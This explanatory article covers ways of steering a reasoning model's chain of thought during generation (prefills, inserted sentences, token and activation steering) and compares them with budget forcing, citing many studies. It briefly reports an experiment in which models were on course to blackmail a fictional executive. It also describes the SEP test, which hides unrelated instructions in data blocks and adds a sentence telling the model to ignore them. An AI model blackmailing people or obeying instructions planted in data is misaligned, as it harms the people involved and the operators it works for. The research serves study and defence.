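# Steering a reasoning model's intermediate steps during generation, and how this differs from budget forcing

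## How a reasoning model produces its thinking, and where it can be changed

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate reasoning, called its chain of thought (CoT) or thinking, before it gives a final answer. OpenAI's o1 made the design popular in 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a recipe for training such models a few months later, and by late 2026 all the leading models work this way. The model writes its thinking as ordinary text, a piece at a time, so whoever runs it can change the thinking before it is complete. They can add a sentence, delete one, ban a word, or alter the internal calculation that produces the next word. Changing what the model thinks or how it reasons in this way is a guided intervention. Budget forcing is a cruder method that controls only how long the thinking runs.

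Raschka (2026), in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, warns against taking the word "reasoning" literally and says it means only that the model outputs a trace that works through the task step by step. In DeepSeek's recipe, as he describes it, the model attempts maths and coding problems, and a program checks the answers, giving a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The reward also covers the answer's format but not the content of the thinking, so nobody designed the wording of the thinking. Habits such as backtracking and self-correction appeared anyway.

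### One token at a time

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which contains about 128,000 tokens for the open models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The software running the model draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

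A reasoning model does this in two stages. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) sets them out with $x$ for the prompt, $r_1, \dots, r_k$ for the tokens of thinking and $y_1, \dots, y_m$ for the tokens of the answer. Lightly adapted to show the random draw, the two rules are:

$$r_i \sim p(\,\cdot \mid x,\; r_1, \dots, r_{i-1})$$

$$y_j \sim p(\,\cdot \mid x,\; r_1, \dots, r_k,\; y_1, \dots, y_{j-1})$$

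Each thinking token depends on the prompt and the thinking so far. Each answer token depends on the prompt, all of the thinking, and the answer so far. The $p$ is the same in both lines because a single set of weights generates both the thinking and the answer. Two special tokens, the start-of-thinking marker and the end-of-thinking marker, separate the thinking from the answer.

*Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) prints the template for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. It begins with a line stating the requested reasoning effort on a scale from 1 to 100, followed by the user's question, a token that opens the model's turn, and the start-of-thinking marker. Because the marker is already there when generation begins, the first token the model produces is part of its thinking. The thinking continues until the model produces the end-of-thinking marker, which has a probability like any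 other token. In the non-thinking mode of DeepSeek-V4, the model writes its answer directly after an end-of-thinking marker, and $r$ is empty.

Multiplying all these probabilities together gives the probability of one complete run:

$$p(r, y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} p(r_i \mid x, r_{<i}) \; \prod_{j=1}^{m} p(y_j \mid x, r, y_{<j})$$

Here $r_{<i}$ is the thinking before token $i$, and $y_{<j}$ is the answer before token $j$. Two runs of the same prompt usually produce different thinking. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) build their method in *Thought Branches* on this fact. A reasoning model defines a distribution over many possible chains of thought, and they argue that a single chain is a poor basis for claims about what caused an answer.

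The division into two stages is less clear in agents, because a model that uses tools may think, call a tool, read the result and think again. When tools are involved, DeepSeek-V4 keeps all of this thinking for the whole conversation; in ordinary chat it discards the thinking from earlier turns whenever the user sends a new message. So a sentence that someone inserts into an agent's thinking on the first turn can still be in the model's input on the twentieth.

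### What one inserted sentence does

Suppose someone stops the model after $i$ tokens of thinking and inserts a sentence $s$. The model then samples the next token from $p(\,\cdot \mid x, r_1, \dots, r_i, s)$ instead of $p(\,\cdot \mid x, r_1, \dots, r_i)$, and $s$ remains in the condition for every later thinking token and every answer token. Nothing before $s$ changes. The formula has no term for who wrote a token, so $s$ enters the calculation in the same way as the model's own words.

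This shows that the sentence *can* matter, but not how much, since $s$ might shift every later probability only slightly and change no answers.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, measured this effect in a small text world where OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b had to fetch a key, pass a door and reach a goal. They cut the thinking off partway, added one sentence saying that the model's second-choice move was correct, and forced an immediate choice. When the move the model would eventually have made had a probability below 70%, the model switched to the suggested move every time. When that probability was 95% or more, it still switched in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence changed the choice in only 9.6%.

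Another test combined the prompt from one decision with the thinking from another. The model gave the move that matched the borrowed thinking a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the move that matched the actual prompt. All of these results come from one model in one toy world. The figures probably also overstate the effect in a full run, because the model had to choose immediately, without further thinking in which it might undo the suggestion.

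### The places an outsider can act

The left column below shows an invented trace for a prompt that asks for 17 × 24, and the right column marks where someone running the model can intervene.

| The trace | What an outsider can do here |
|---|---|
| *start-of-thinking marker* | |
| I need 17 × 24. | **Opening words:** write the first words of the thinking |
| Split it up. 17 × 20 is 340. | **Step boundary:** pause after a step, then insert, rewrite, delete or regenerate text |
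| 17 × 4 is | **Next token:** ban, favour or force a particular token |
| 68, so the total is 408. | **Internal activations:** change the numbers inside the model as it computes a token |
| *end-of-thinking marker* | **End of thinking:** block the marker, or force it early |
| The answer is 408. | |

An operator can set the opening words of the thinking with a prefill, which is text placed in the model's turn that the model continues as if it had written it. Anthropic's Claude models long offered this feature for ordinary answers. With a reasoning model, the operator puts the text just after the start-of-thinking marker. In the notation above, a prefill fixes $r_1$ through some $r_n$, and the model generates the rest.

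A step boundary can be the end of a sentence, a paragraph break, or a word such as "wait" that tends to introduce a change of direction. The operator has to decide where the replacement text comes from. On-policy text is sampled from the model itself, given the thinking up to that point. Off-policy text comes from a person, another model, or the same model in a different context. Macar and colleagues count an edit as on-policy if the model could plausibly have produced it there.

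Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing, for example, doubt or ethical concern into the thinking of models that were on course to blackmail a fictional executive. Off-policy sentences, which the model had not generated itself, barely changed the rate of blackmail. Sentences with similar meanings resampled from the model changed it much more, in some cases eliminating blackmail entirely. In the grid-world experiment, by contrast, a sentence supplied from outside usually flipped the decision. The results may differ partly because Macar and colleagues let the model continue thinking after the insertion.

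Steering the next token means changing the token probabilities before the model samples from them. In *REACT*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show that a single token can have a large effect on what follows. They used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, which typically opens its thinking with "Okay, so I'm". On a set of harmful requests, they added a vector to the model's activations once, at the third token, then let the model continue without further intervention. In 94% of the pairs they could compare, the next token changed from "I" to "the". The share of runs in which both the thinking and the answer were safe rose by about 51 percentage points.

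They then tested the two parts of the change separately. Forcing the new token without editing the activations gained about 50 points, while editing the activations but keeping the old token gained nothing, so nearly all of the benefit came from the new token. However, their models were small, and the gains were far smaller in a single-run test on Qwen3-8B, which has no such distilled training and was already fairly safe.

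The activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes to produce its token probabilities. Changing them does not guarantee control over the outcome. When Okcu and colleagues added a steering vector near the end of the thinking, the model switched to the intended move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as with a random vector of the same size.

The last place to intervene is the end-of-thinking marker, whose position determines $k$, the length of the thinking. Budget forcing acts on this marker. An operator can also guide the model here by adding a final reminder just before it starts its answer.

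### How this differs from prompting, fine-tuning and voting

Prompting changes $x$ before the model generates its first token. *Thinking Intervention* illustrates how intervening differs, using a request for an itinerary without any commas. Prompt engineering adds a line to the request: "Ensure the answer does not use any commas." The intervention puts nearly the same words after the start-of-thinking marker, in the first person: "I should ensure the answer does not use any commas." The operator can also intervene later, after reading the thinking so far, to respond to a mistake in it, which is impossible with a prompt written in advance.

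*Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* uses attention maps, which record how much each token draws on each earlier token, to explain why position might matter. During the thinking, most of the attention went to earlier thinking and little went to the prompt. Attention maps are weak evidence about causes, but the borrowed-thinking experiment of Okcu and colleagues tests a cause and supports the same explanation.

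Fine-tuning changes $p$ itself by altering the model's weights, which affects its behaviour on every later prompt. An intervention affects only one run and leaves the weights unchanged.

Sampling many answers and voting changes neither $x$ nor $p$. The operator draws several complete runs and takes the most common answer, without altering any run in progress. DeepSeek uses a related method for formal proofs, in which the model generates candidate solutions, a self-verification step filters them, and a second agent receives the remaining ones as guidance. Unlike voting, resampling is an intervention when it is used to pick a continuation with some desired property. It returns to a chosen point inside one chain, keeps everything before that point, and regenerates what follows.

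### Accuracy and token cost

Two measures recur in this field. Accuracy is the share of test problems on which the final answer is correct, preferably averaged over several runs because outputs vary randomly between them. On a test of instruction following, an answer is correct if it satisfies every stated constraint. Token count is the number of tokens generated to produce an answer, including the thinking, any drafts the operator discards, and anything a helper model writes.

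Comparing methods by accuracy alone favors those that use more tokens. Many models now have an effort setting that raises accuracy by using more tokens. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chips for running language models, reports DeepSeek's figures for V4.1-Flash. Raising the effort from 25 to 100 increases average accuracy on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3%, but uses roughly 2.5 times as many output tokens. On the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, an answer grows from 4,600 tokens to 11,400. An intervention that gained nine points with the same increase in tokens would only match the model's built-in effort setting.

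Extra effort also doesn't reliably improve accuracy. *GTAGym* (2026) compared the "high" and "max" settings of DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi models on 150 video-game tasks and found no consistent improvement at "max". The comparison was loose, with one run for each "high" result, but it is reason enough to report both numbers.

Some methods require a lot of computation. *Thinking Intervention* also tested a second model that monitored and rewrote the first model's thinking. This sometimes worked better than handwritten insertions, but the extra computation may make it impractical. Macar and colleagues generated 100 continuations for each sentence they studied and consider their method better suited to offline analysis than to live monitoring.

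### Who can intervene

Anyone who runs an open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters are public, can make changes at every place listed in the table. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) alone tests 15 such models, from 4 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters. The largest need far more hardware than most people own.

Users of closed models usually have no such access. OpenAI bills reasoning tokens as output but does not return their text. Claude's users get either a summary of the thinking or none of it, according to Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking*, and when the service omits the thinking, it ignores any text a user writes in its place. Claude models from version 4.6 onwards no longer support prefill, as Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026) notes. Users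 of closed models can still write a better prompt, and on many models they can turn the effort up or down.

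## Budget forcing and control over how long a model thinks

Budget forcing controls how long a model thinks by blocking or forcing its end-of-thinking marker, so the operator doesn't have to decide what the model should think. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues introduced the method in *s1* (2025). OpenAI had shown with o1 that accuracy rises when a model spends more computation on each question, which researchers call test-time scaling, but it had not published its method. Muennighoff and colleagues wanted the simplest way to reproduce the effect.

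s1-32B was made by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on 1,000 questions with chains of thought from one of Google's Gemini models. The training took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs. s1-32B wrote long chains of thought and closed them with an end-of-thinking marker that an operator could control.

### The s1 procedure

The operator picks a maximum number of thinking tokens, a number of times to extend the thinking, or both. Generation then goes as follows.

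1. The model thinks as usual while the software counts its tokens.
2. If the count reaches the maximum, the software appends the end-of-thinking marker and the words "Final Answer:", and the model gives the best answer it has.
3. If the model produces the marker while extensions remain, the software discards the marker and appends "Wait" to the thinking.
4. The model continues from "Wait", and the process repeats until the extensions or the tokens run out.

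In the paper's example, the model is asked how many times the letter r occurs in "raspberry". It goes through the word letter by letter, misses one r in the double r, and arrives at 2. When it tries to stop, the software replaces the marker with "Wait". The model then rereads the question, spells the word out again, and corrects its answer to 3. The word "Wait" contains no information about where the mistake was, or whether there was one.

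### Measuring control over length

Muennighoff and colleagues proposed three metrics for methods of this kind. Let $T$ be a set of test runs, where each run uses an average of $t$ thinking tokens and has accuracy $f(t)$.

$$\text{Control} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} \mathbf{1}\,[\,t_{\min} \le t \le t_{\max}\,]$$

$$\text{Scaling} = \frac{1}{\binom{|T|}{2}} \sum_{\substack{s,\,t \,\in\, T \\ s<t}} \frac{f(t)-f(s)}{t-s}$$

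$$\text{Performance} = \max_{t \in T} f(t)$$

Control is the share of runs that stay within the length limits. Scaling is the average slope of accuracy against tokens over every pair of runs. Performance is the highest accuracy reached at any length.

On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, budget forcing had 100% control, a scaling score of 15 and a best accuracy of 56.7%. Putting a token limit in the prompt gave 40% control, a scaling score of −24 and a best accuracy of 40.0%, because s1-32B could not reliably count its own tokens. Limiting the number of reasoning steps did little better, because the model wrote longer steps when it had fewer of them. Asking for short or long thinking gave a higher scaling score than budget forcing, though from only two runs, and its best accuracy was 36.7%.

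Stated limits don't work much better on some newer models. In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) prompted Qwen3-14B to reason concisely within a limit, which they varied from 512 to 16,384 tokens. On graduate-level science questions, the median length of the thinking went from about 3,740 tokens to 3,925.

Muennighoff and colleagues also tried rejection sampling, which draws complete runs until one is short enough. It controlled length perfectly, but its slope was −35, meaning accuracy fell as they allowed longer runs. They suspect that short runs tend to come from the model being on the right track from the start, while long runs contain mistakes and backtracking. If so, length partly reflects difficulty, and cutting a long run short won't turn it into one that was on the right track from the start.

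A method can get a positive slope on the scaling metric just by doing badly at short lengths, even if its longest runs are no better than the unmodified model's.

### What s1-32B gained

These are the published scores from early 2025, with the number of extra problems worked out from the percentages.

| Test | Problems | Without budget forcing | With budget forcing | Extra problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
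| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 30 | 50.0% | 56.7% | 2 |
| MATH500 (competition maths) | 500 | 92.6% | 93.0% | 2 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 198 | 56.6% | 59.6% | 6 |

The headline gain of 6.7 points on AIME amounts to two more problems solved, which could easily be luck. When the same paper compared two versions of the model whose scores differed by one AIME problem, the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −13 to +20 points.

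Some of the gains also come from capping the number of tokens, not from "Wait". With only a cap of about 30,000 tokens, which lets a model stuck in a loop still give an answer, s1-32B reached 93.0% on MATH500 and 57.6% on GPQA Diamond. That accounts for the whole MATH500 gain and two of the six additional GPQA problems it solved.

The choice of word made a small difference. After two extensions with "Wait", s1-32B scored 53.3% on AIME, one problem more than with "Hmm" or "Alternatively". All three words gave 59.6% on GPQA Diamond. When the marker was blocked and nothing was added, the model scored 55.1% on GPQA Diamond and 90.2% on MATH500, both lower than with no intervention.

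Accuracy on AIME flattened out at six extensions, and Muennighoff and colleagues warn that blocking the marker too often can send the model into repetitive loops. They suggest rotating between different words or penalising repeated tokens as possible remedies.

### How much of the curve comes from truncation

Budget forcing combines methods for shortening and lengthening a model's thinking, and a plot of accuracy against tokens shows the results of both on one line. Wu (2025) separated them in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* and concluded that most of the upward slope comes from the shortening.

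Wu forced s1 and three other models to answer at progressively lower limits on thinking length. Accuracy fell with the limit in all four, including two Qwen2.5 models with no training on long chains of thought. Each problem needs a certain amount of working, so every cut in the limit makes the model answer a few more problems too early. Wu set the highest limit at a length that fewer than 10% of runs exceeded, so accuracy there is simply the model's normal accuracy. Raising the limit brings accuracy back up to that level, which can look as if the model gets smarter as it thinks for longer.

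Carlon and colleagues found the same pattern when they stopped a model's thinking early. Qwen3-14B scored 50.4% on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, with no thinking. It scored 60.0% after 512 tokens of thinking, 70.8% after 2,048 and 76.6% after 8,192. It scored 76.8% when allowed to finish.

Wu contrasts this with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained purely by reinforcement learning. As that model's thinking grew longer during training, its accuracy rose to new highs. Capping the length of thinking after training can only lower the maximum accuracy. This seems right, and it makes a high scaling score much less impressive than it looks.

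Truncation is still useful when tokens are scarce. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5-4B a limit of about 4,000 tokens, and it ran out on every AIME problem and 96% of GPQA Diamond questions. Ending the thinking and forcing an answer raised accuracy by 8.9 points on AIME and 56.2 on GPQA Diamond. Some of that gain comes from giving any answer at all, but guessing among four options would give only 25%, so the unfinished thinking must have contained much useful work. Long chains are also often longer than necessary. Wu found that s1 could still answer some problems correctly with a third of its original output.

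### What happens after "Wait"

To test lengthening, Wu appended "Wait" to s1's output up to seven times. Accuracy rose at the fourth "Wait" and fell at the fifth, as the model's answer to a single problem switched back and forth. Average accuracy was steady before that, but the problems s1 solved still changed. Of two particular problems, it solved only the first after one "Wait" and only the second after two. An operator who doesn't know the right answer therefore can't tell when to stop adding "Wait".

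Wu then ran four other models on AIME 2024 three times each, with two "Wait"s per problem, and counted how often anything changed.

| Model | Answer unchanged by first "Wait" | Answer unchanged by second "Wait" | Second response identical to the one before | Accuracy at first, after one "Wait", after two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85% | 98.3% | 86.7% | 28.3%, 30%, 30% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 85.6% | 87.8% | 12% | 13.3%, 14.4%, 15.6% |
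| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 70% | 82% | 1.1% | 15.6%, 16.7%, 18.9% |
| R1-distill-Qwen-32B | 98.9% | 97.8% | 55.6% | 77.8%, 77.8%, 77.8% |

The last model is the only dedicated reasoning model in the table, a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on the output of its R1 model. The first "Wait" changed one of its 90 answers (three runs of 30 problems). More than half of its second responses were word-for-word copies of the first. Models often opened with a phrase such as "Let's re-check this" and then copied the same solution, which Wu calls fake reflection.

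Making the sampling more random reduced the copying, but Qwen2.5-72B's initial accuracy fell to 1.7%. Wu's procedure differs a little from the original, because he sent the whole conversation back to these models with "Wait" at the end instead of blocking a marker inside the thinking. The samples are also small. Even so, the table shows little sign of the models reconsidering.

### What another look is worth

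A short calculation explains why "Wait" can help one model and hurt another. Let $a$ be the model's current accuracy, $p$ the chance that another look repairs a wrong answer, and $q$ the chance that it breaks a right one. After one more look, the right answers are those that were right and survived, plus those that were wrong and got repaired:

$$a' = a(1-q) + (1-a)p$$

Subtracting $a$ gives the change in accuracy:

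$$a' - a = (1-a)\,p - a\,q$$

Take some illustrative numbers, which come from no experiment: $a = 0.5$, $p = 0.20$ and $q = 0.06$. The look repairs 10% of all answers and breaks 3%, for a gain of 7 points. Now suppose the model starts at 90% accuracy with the same $p$ and $q$. There are few wrong answers left to repair and many right ones to break, and the look *costs* 3.4 points. The break-even accuracy is

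$$a^* = \frac{p}{p+q}$$

or about 77% here. A model above that level should stop.

If $p$ and $q$ stay the same on every look, the effect of $t$ looks is

$$a_t = a^* - (1-p-q)^t\,(a^* - a_0)$$

With the numbers above, accuracy rises from 50% to 57%, 62.2% and 66.0%, and approaches 77% without passing it, so a plateau needs no special explanation. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) proposes the same kind of formula for models that repeatedly correct their own answers, in which accuracy has a ceiling and the gap below it shrinks by a constant factor each round.

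$q$ also matters in practice. *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) stopped Qwen3 and gpt-oss models at different points in their thinking and found that accuracy generally rose as they thought longer, but some runs went from a right answer to a wrong one. In Wu's table, Qwen2.5-72B changed 27 of its 90 answers after the first "Wait" and went from 14 right to 15. R1-distill-Qwen-32B's answers barely changed, so $p$ and $q$ must both have been tiny.

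### Later tests of repeated "Wait"s

With fixed $p$ and $q$, accuracy can rise or fall towards a limit, but it can't rise and then fall. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) reports a rise followed by a fall in three small models distilled from R1. In one example, on the grade-school maths problems of GSM8K, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as average thinking grew from 385 tokens to 1,100, then fell to 70.3% by 15,980 tokens. Later looks must therefore be less likely to repair a wrong answer or more likely to break a right one.

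Ghosal and colleagues think the answer is variance. They imagine the model's answers as one bell curve and the reward as another, centred on the right answer. Let $d$ be the distance between the two centres and $v$ the sum of the two variances. The expected reward is then

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi v}}\; e^{-d^2/(2v)}$$

If the model's typical answer is far from the right one, spreading the answers out at first puts more of them near the right one. The benefit peaks when $v$ equals $d^2$, and beyond that, more spread leaves fewer answers near the right one. In the smallest of the three models, the spread of sampled answers grew with repeated "Wait"s. The paper calls the early gains an illusion. That seems too strong, since 87.3% is a real score, but it is fair to say that a wider spread of answers is not better reasoning.

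Metel, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Long, but Short*, attribute the decline to accumulated text. Each extension adds more thinking to the model's context, some of it wrong or contradictory, and the model has trouble focusing on one line of reasoning. Their method, Min-Seek, keeps inducing new rounds of thinking but lets the model see only the prompt, its first round and the shortest extra round so far. On five reasoning tasks, the accuracy of two small R1-distilled models stayed stable over many more rounds than with budget forcing and exceeded budget forcing's peak, which fits their explanation. However, Min-Seek does much more than control length, because it also selects which thoughts the model can see.

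Other retests disagree about whether "Wait" helps. *The Markovian Thinker* (2025) allowed up to 20 extensions on R1-distilled models and found that budget forcing did worse than normal sampling in almost all cases. It attributes this to the models already checking themselves and backtracking, so that a nudge from outside makes them second-guess a sound result. Taveekitworachai and Pipatanakul, in *Wait, Do We Need to Wait?*, a blog post for the 2026 ICLR conference, asked whether budget forcing carries over to other model families, whether it works on models without reasoning training, and whether other keywords can replace "Wait". They too report that it helps in some cases but not in others. Wang, Feng and colleagues, in *Wait, We Don’t Need to “Wait”! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, ban the word instead.

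An operator with spare tokens could instead sample several chains and take a vote. Ghosal and colleagues found that, at a budget of 16,000 tokens, voting beat extending one chain, by up to 22%. *The Sequential Edge* reports the reverse for five open models, with chains that built on earlier attempts beating independent ones in 95.6% of configurations with equal compute. The results may conflict because refining a previous attempt is a different procedure from appending a single word.

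### A learned replacement for "Wait"

Ringel, Tolochinsky and Romano (2025), in *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling*, asked whether training could find something better than "Wait", which was a guess at what would make a model continue usefully. They added a new token to the vocabularies of three R1-distilled models and trained only its embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token in the model. They started from the embedding of "Wait" and left all other weights unchanged.

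During training, the software replaced the end-of-thinking marker with the new token once per problem, and the model continued to an answer. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the embedding, rewarding correct answers and use of the required format. Training took about five days per model on eight GPUs. The table shows accuracy on a corrected version of GSM8K and on AIME 2025, with up to three extensions.

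| Test and model | No forcing | "Wait" | Learned token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen 1.5B | 78.1% | 80.1% | 83.7% |
| GSM8K, Qwen 7B | 88.8% | 91.7% | 94.9% |
| GSM8K, Llama 8B | 78.4% | 84.9% | 93.8% |
| AIME 2025, Qwen 1.5B | 23.3% | 23.5% | 22.4% |
| AIME 2025, Qwen 7B | 36.4% | 36.8% | 36.1% |
| AIME 2025, Llama 8B | 29.3% | 30.3% | 30.3% |

The learned token clearly beats "Wait" on the easy problems, but neither helps much on the hard ones. Ringel and colleagues found that, in general, the learned token brought no significant improvement where "Wait" brought none. In terms of the formula, a better signal to continue can raise $p$ when the model is capable of finding the mistake, but it can't supply mathematics the model hasn't learned.

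Part of the gain came from formatting. When graded by a simple script that accepts only answers inside a particular box, the smallest model improved on GSM8K by almost 15 points, from 66.0% to 80.9%. The improvement shrank to 5.6 points when a second language model judged the answers that the script could not read, because the learned token had raised the share of boxed answers from 83% to 96%. With "Wait", accuracy fell by 3 points under the script alone but rose by 2 when the judge was added. Small gains from budget forcing are therefore suspect when a paper doesn't explain how it graded the answers.

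### Trained effort settings

Released models now mostly control the length of their thinking through trained effort settings, such as the effort line in DeepSeek's template, and the model ends the thinking itself. The gpt-oss models have a similar line with low, medium and high levels. Raschka stresses that adding such a line to an arbitrary model would not have the same effect, because the model has to learn what the levels mean.

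Inkling, an open-weight model from Thinking Machines Lab, learned this from a price on tokens. Each training prompt stated an effort level $e$ between 0 and 1, and the reward was probably something like

$$R = R_{\text{task}} - \lambda(e)\,n$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens and the price $\lambda(e)$ is higher when the requested effort is lower. The exact formula is not public. The Chinese company Moonshot used a stricter rule for Kimi K3. On simple tasks with checkable answers, it kept the usual 1-or-0 reward, but any response over its token budget earned −1. Moonshot trained nine specialists this way, one for each combination of three effort levels and three kinds of task, and then combined them into a single model.

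Forced stops are still used alongside these settings. NVIDIA's *Thinking Budget Control (Thinking-Token Limiter)* describes serving software that counts thinking tokens and forces the end-of-thinking marker once the count reaches the budget. By default, it allows up to 10% extra for the model to finish its sentence. For some models, NVIDIA also offers a "low effort" option that only advises the model to think less. To prepare Nemotron 3 Ultra for forced stops, NVIDIA trained it on chains of thought cut off at random points and followed by the original answers. Qwen3 gained the ability to handle a forced stop without such training. None of the six open-weight recipes that Raschka describes appends "Wait".

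A lower effort setting and a forced stop can use the same number of tokens but differ in accuracy. Carlon and colleagues let gpt-oss finish at low or medium effort, then cut off a high-effort run on the same question at the same length. The finished runs were 14.5 to 26.3 points more accurate. At a deadline of 512 tokens, lower effort did better mostly because it finished sooner. When neither run had finished, the differences were smaller and mixed. High effort could reach higher final accuracy if given time to finish. Under a tight deadline, it is therefore better to choose a lower effort from the start than to interrupt a higher-effort run.

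Training a model under a short token limit can also keep it from reasoning for longer when the limit is raised. Zavidnyi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on maths with a limit of about 4,000 tokens per attempt. At that limit, the trained model beat its untrained version by 34.8 points on AIME. With 64,000 tokens available, it did 30.2 points worse, and used only about 5,000 tokens on average, compared with 27,000 for the untrained version. The training had changed how the model reasoned, and budget forcing did not restore the longer reasoning. When the researchers removed the trained model's answer and appended "Wait" up to four times, it wrote roughly 2,600 more tokens. Its accuracy at the 64,000-token limit did not change on AIME, and rose by 2.7 points on GPQA Diamond and 5.0 points on a coding test.

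Moonshot had a similar problem with fixed budgets and addressed it during training. It trained Kimi K2.5 in alternating phases, with and without a token budget, so that the model kept training on long solutions. In a test on an earlier Kimi model, the method reduced token use by 25 to 30% with little change in benchmark scores.

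## Inserting instructions into the thinking

Thinking Intervention inserts a sentence with specific guidance into a model's reasoning, such as a rule that the answer has to follow, whereas appending "Wait" in budget forcing doesn't specify what to reconsider. Tong Wu and colleagues (not the Wu who analysed budget forcing) introduced Thinking Intervention in March 2025 in *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention*.

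### The intervention function

Before each new token, the software calls a function that reads the prompt $x$ and the thinking so far, $r_{<i}$. The function returns either "no intervention" or a revised chain $\tilde r$. The thinking then grows by this rule:

$$r_{\le i} = \begin{cases} [\,r_{<i},\, r_i\,] \ \text{ with } r_i \sim p(\,\cdot \mid x, r_{<i}) & \text{if the function returns "no intervention"} \\ \tilde r & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

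The square brackets join two pieces of text. Since $\tilde r$ replaces the whole chain so far, the function can add a sentence, delete one or rewrite everything. The definition doesn't specify how the function determines its output, which is the hard part because the reasoning it evaluates is unfinished.

The simple version avoids that judgement. The operator picks a set $S$ of trigger strings and a fixed sentence $v$, and the software watches the end of the chain:

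$$\text{intervene}(x, r_{<i}) = \begin{cases} [\,r_{<i},\, v\,] & \text{if } r_{<i} \text{ ends with a string in } S \\ \text{no intervention} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This method takes almost no extra compute. After an insertion, the chain ends with $v$ rather than the trigger, so the method inserts nothing more until the model writes another trigger.

Tong Wu and colleagues tried triggers at three points. At the start, the trigger is the start-of-thinking marker, so $v$ comes before anything the model writes. At a transition, the trigger is a word such as "wait" or "Hmm", and $v$ prompts the model to check its earlier steps. At the end, the trigger is the end-of-thinking marker, and $v$ is a last reminder before the answer. (Taken literally, the formula would put that reminder after the marker, in the answer itself, so an implementation has to remove the marker first.)

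Inserting instructions at the start of the thinking worked best, and the main experiments insert them only there. At that point there is no reasoning to read, so their results come from a prefill chosen before the model begins and don't test the function's ability to respond to partial reasoning.

### An itinerary without commas

The experiments use four methods to handle requests like the earlier one for an itinerary without commas. A single comma breaks the rule, and itineraries normally contain many, as in "Monday, 3 May".

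| Condition | Added to the prompt | First words of the thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | Nothing | The model's own |
| Sentence in the thinking | Nothing | "I should ensure the answer does not use any commas." |
| Reminder in the prompt | "Ensure the answer does not use any commas." | The model's own |
| Both | The same reminder | The same first-person sentence |

For each test, GPT-4o read the request, picked out the hard constraints and phrased them as a reminder. A short script then added "I should" to the front. The most important comparison is with a reminder in the prompt, because it gives the model the same information in a different place.

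### Results on following instructions

IFEval is a set of 541 prompts with rules that a program can check, such as a minimum word count or a ban on commas. An answer counts as correct only if it satisfies every rule in its prompt. The models were QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, and five Qwen and Llama models distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

| Model | Plain prompt | Sentence in the thinking | Reminder in the prompt | Both |
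|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B | 55.08% | 60.99% | 60.99% | 62.85% |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 70.43% | 75.42% | 72.83% | 74.31% |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 70.43% | 77.08% | 75.23% | 77.63% |
| QwQ-32B | 79.30% | 82.26% | 81.33% | 82.44% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 56.56% | 65.43% | 62.85% | 66.17% |
| R1-Llama-70B | 79.85% | 80.41% | 82.07% | 82.44% |

Tong Wu and colleagues report gains over the plain prompt of 5.74, 4.99, 6.65 and 2.96 points for the four Qwen-based models. (The first gain is 5.91 in the detailed results, a difference of one prompt.) With the largest gain, R1-Qwen-32B answered 36 more prompts correctly.

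Most of this gain comes from restating the rule, whether in the prompt or in the thinking. Averaged over the six models, the sentence in the thinking added 5.0 points and the reminder in the prompt added 3.9. The two tied on R1-Qwen-7B, and the prompt reminder did better by 1.7 points on R1-Llama-70B. Moving the reminder from the prompt into the thinking therefore added only about one point on average, much less than the headline gain. Using both gave the best score on five of the six models, but no condition put the reminder in the prompt twice, so some of that extra gain might come from repetition.

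### Ignoring instructions hidden in data

The evidence for the method is stronger on SEP, a test of whether models can tell instructions from data. Each prompt has a task block, such as a request to explain the legal implications of a statute, and a data block with the text to work on. The data block also contains an unrelated request that the model should ignore, such as "Tell me what a book is primarily made of." Robustness is the share of responses that do not contain the answer to the unrelated request. The sentence inserted at the start of the thinking tells the model to follow instructions in the task block and ignore any in the data block.

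| Model | Plain prompt | Sentence in the thinking | Reminder in the prompt | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B | 57.6% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 62.6% |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 34.0% | 38.4% | 38.4% | 41.8% |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 34.8% | 50.2% | 46.2% | 66.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 22.2% | 31.4% | 36.2% | 43.4% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 44.8% | 53.8% | 48.0% | 57.0% |
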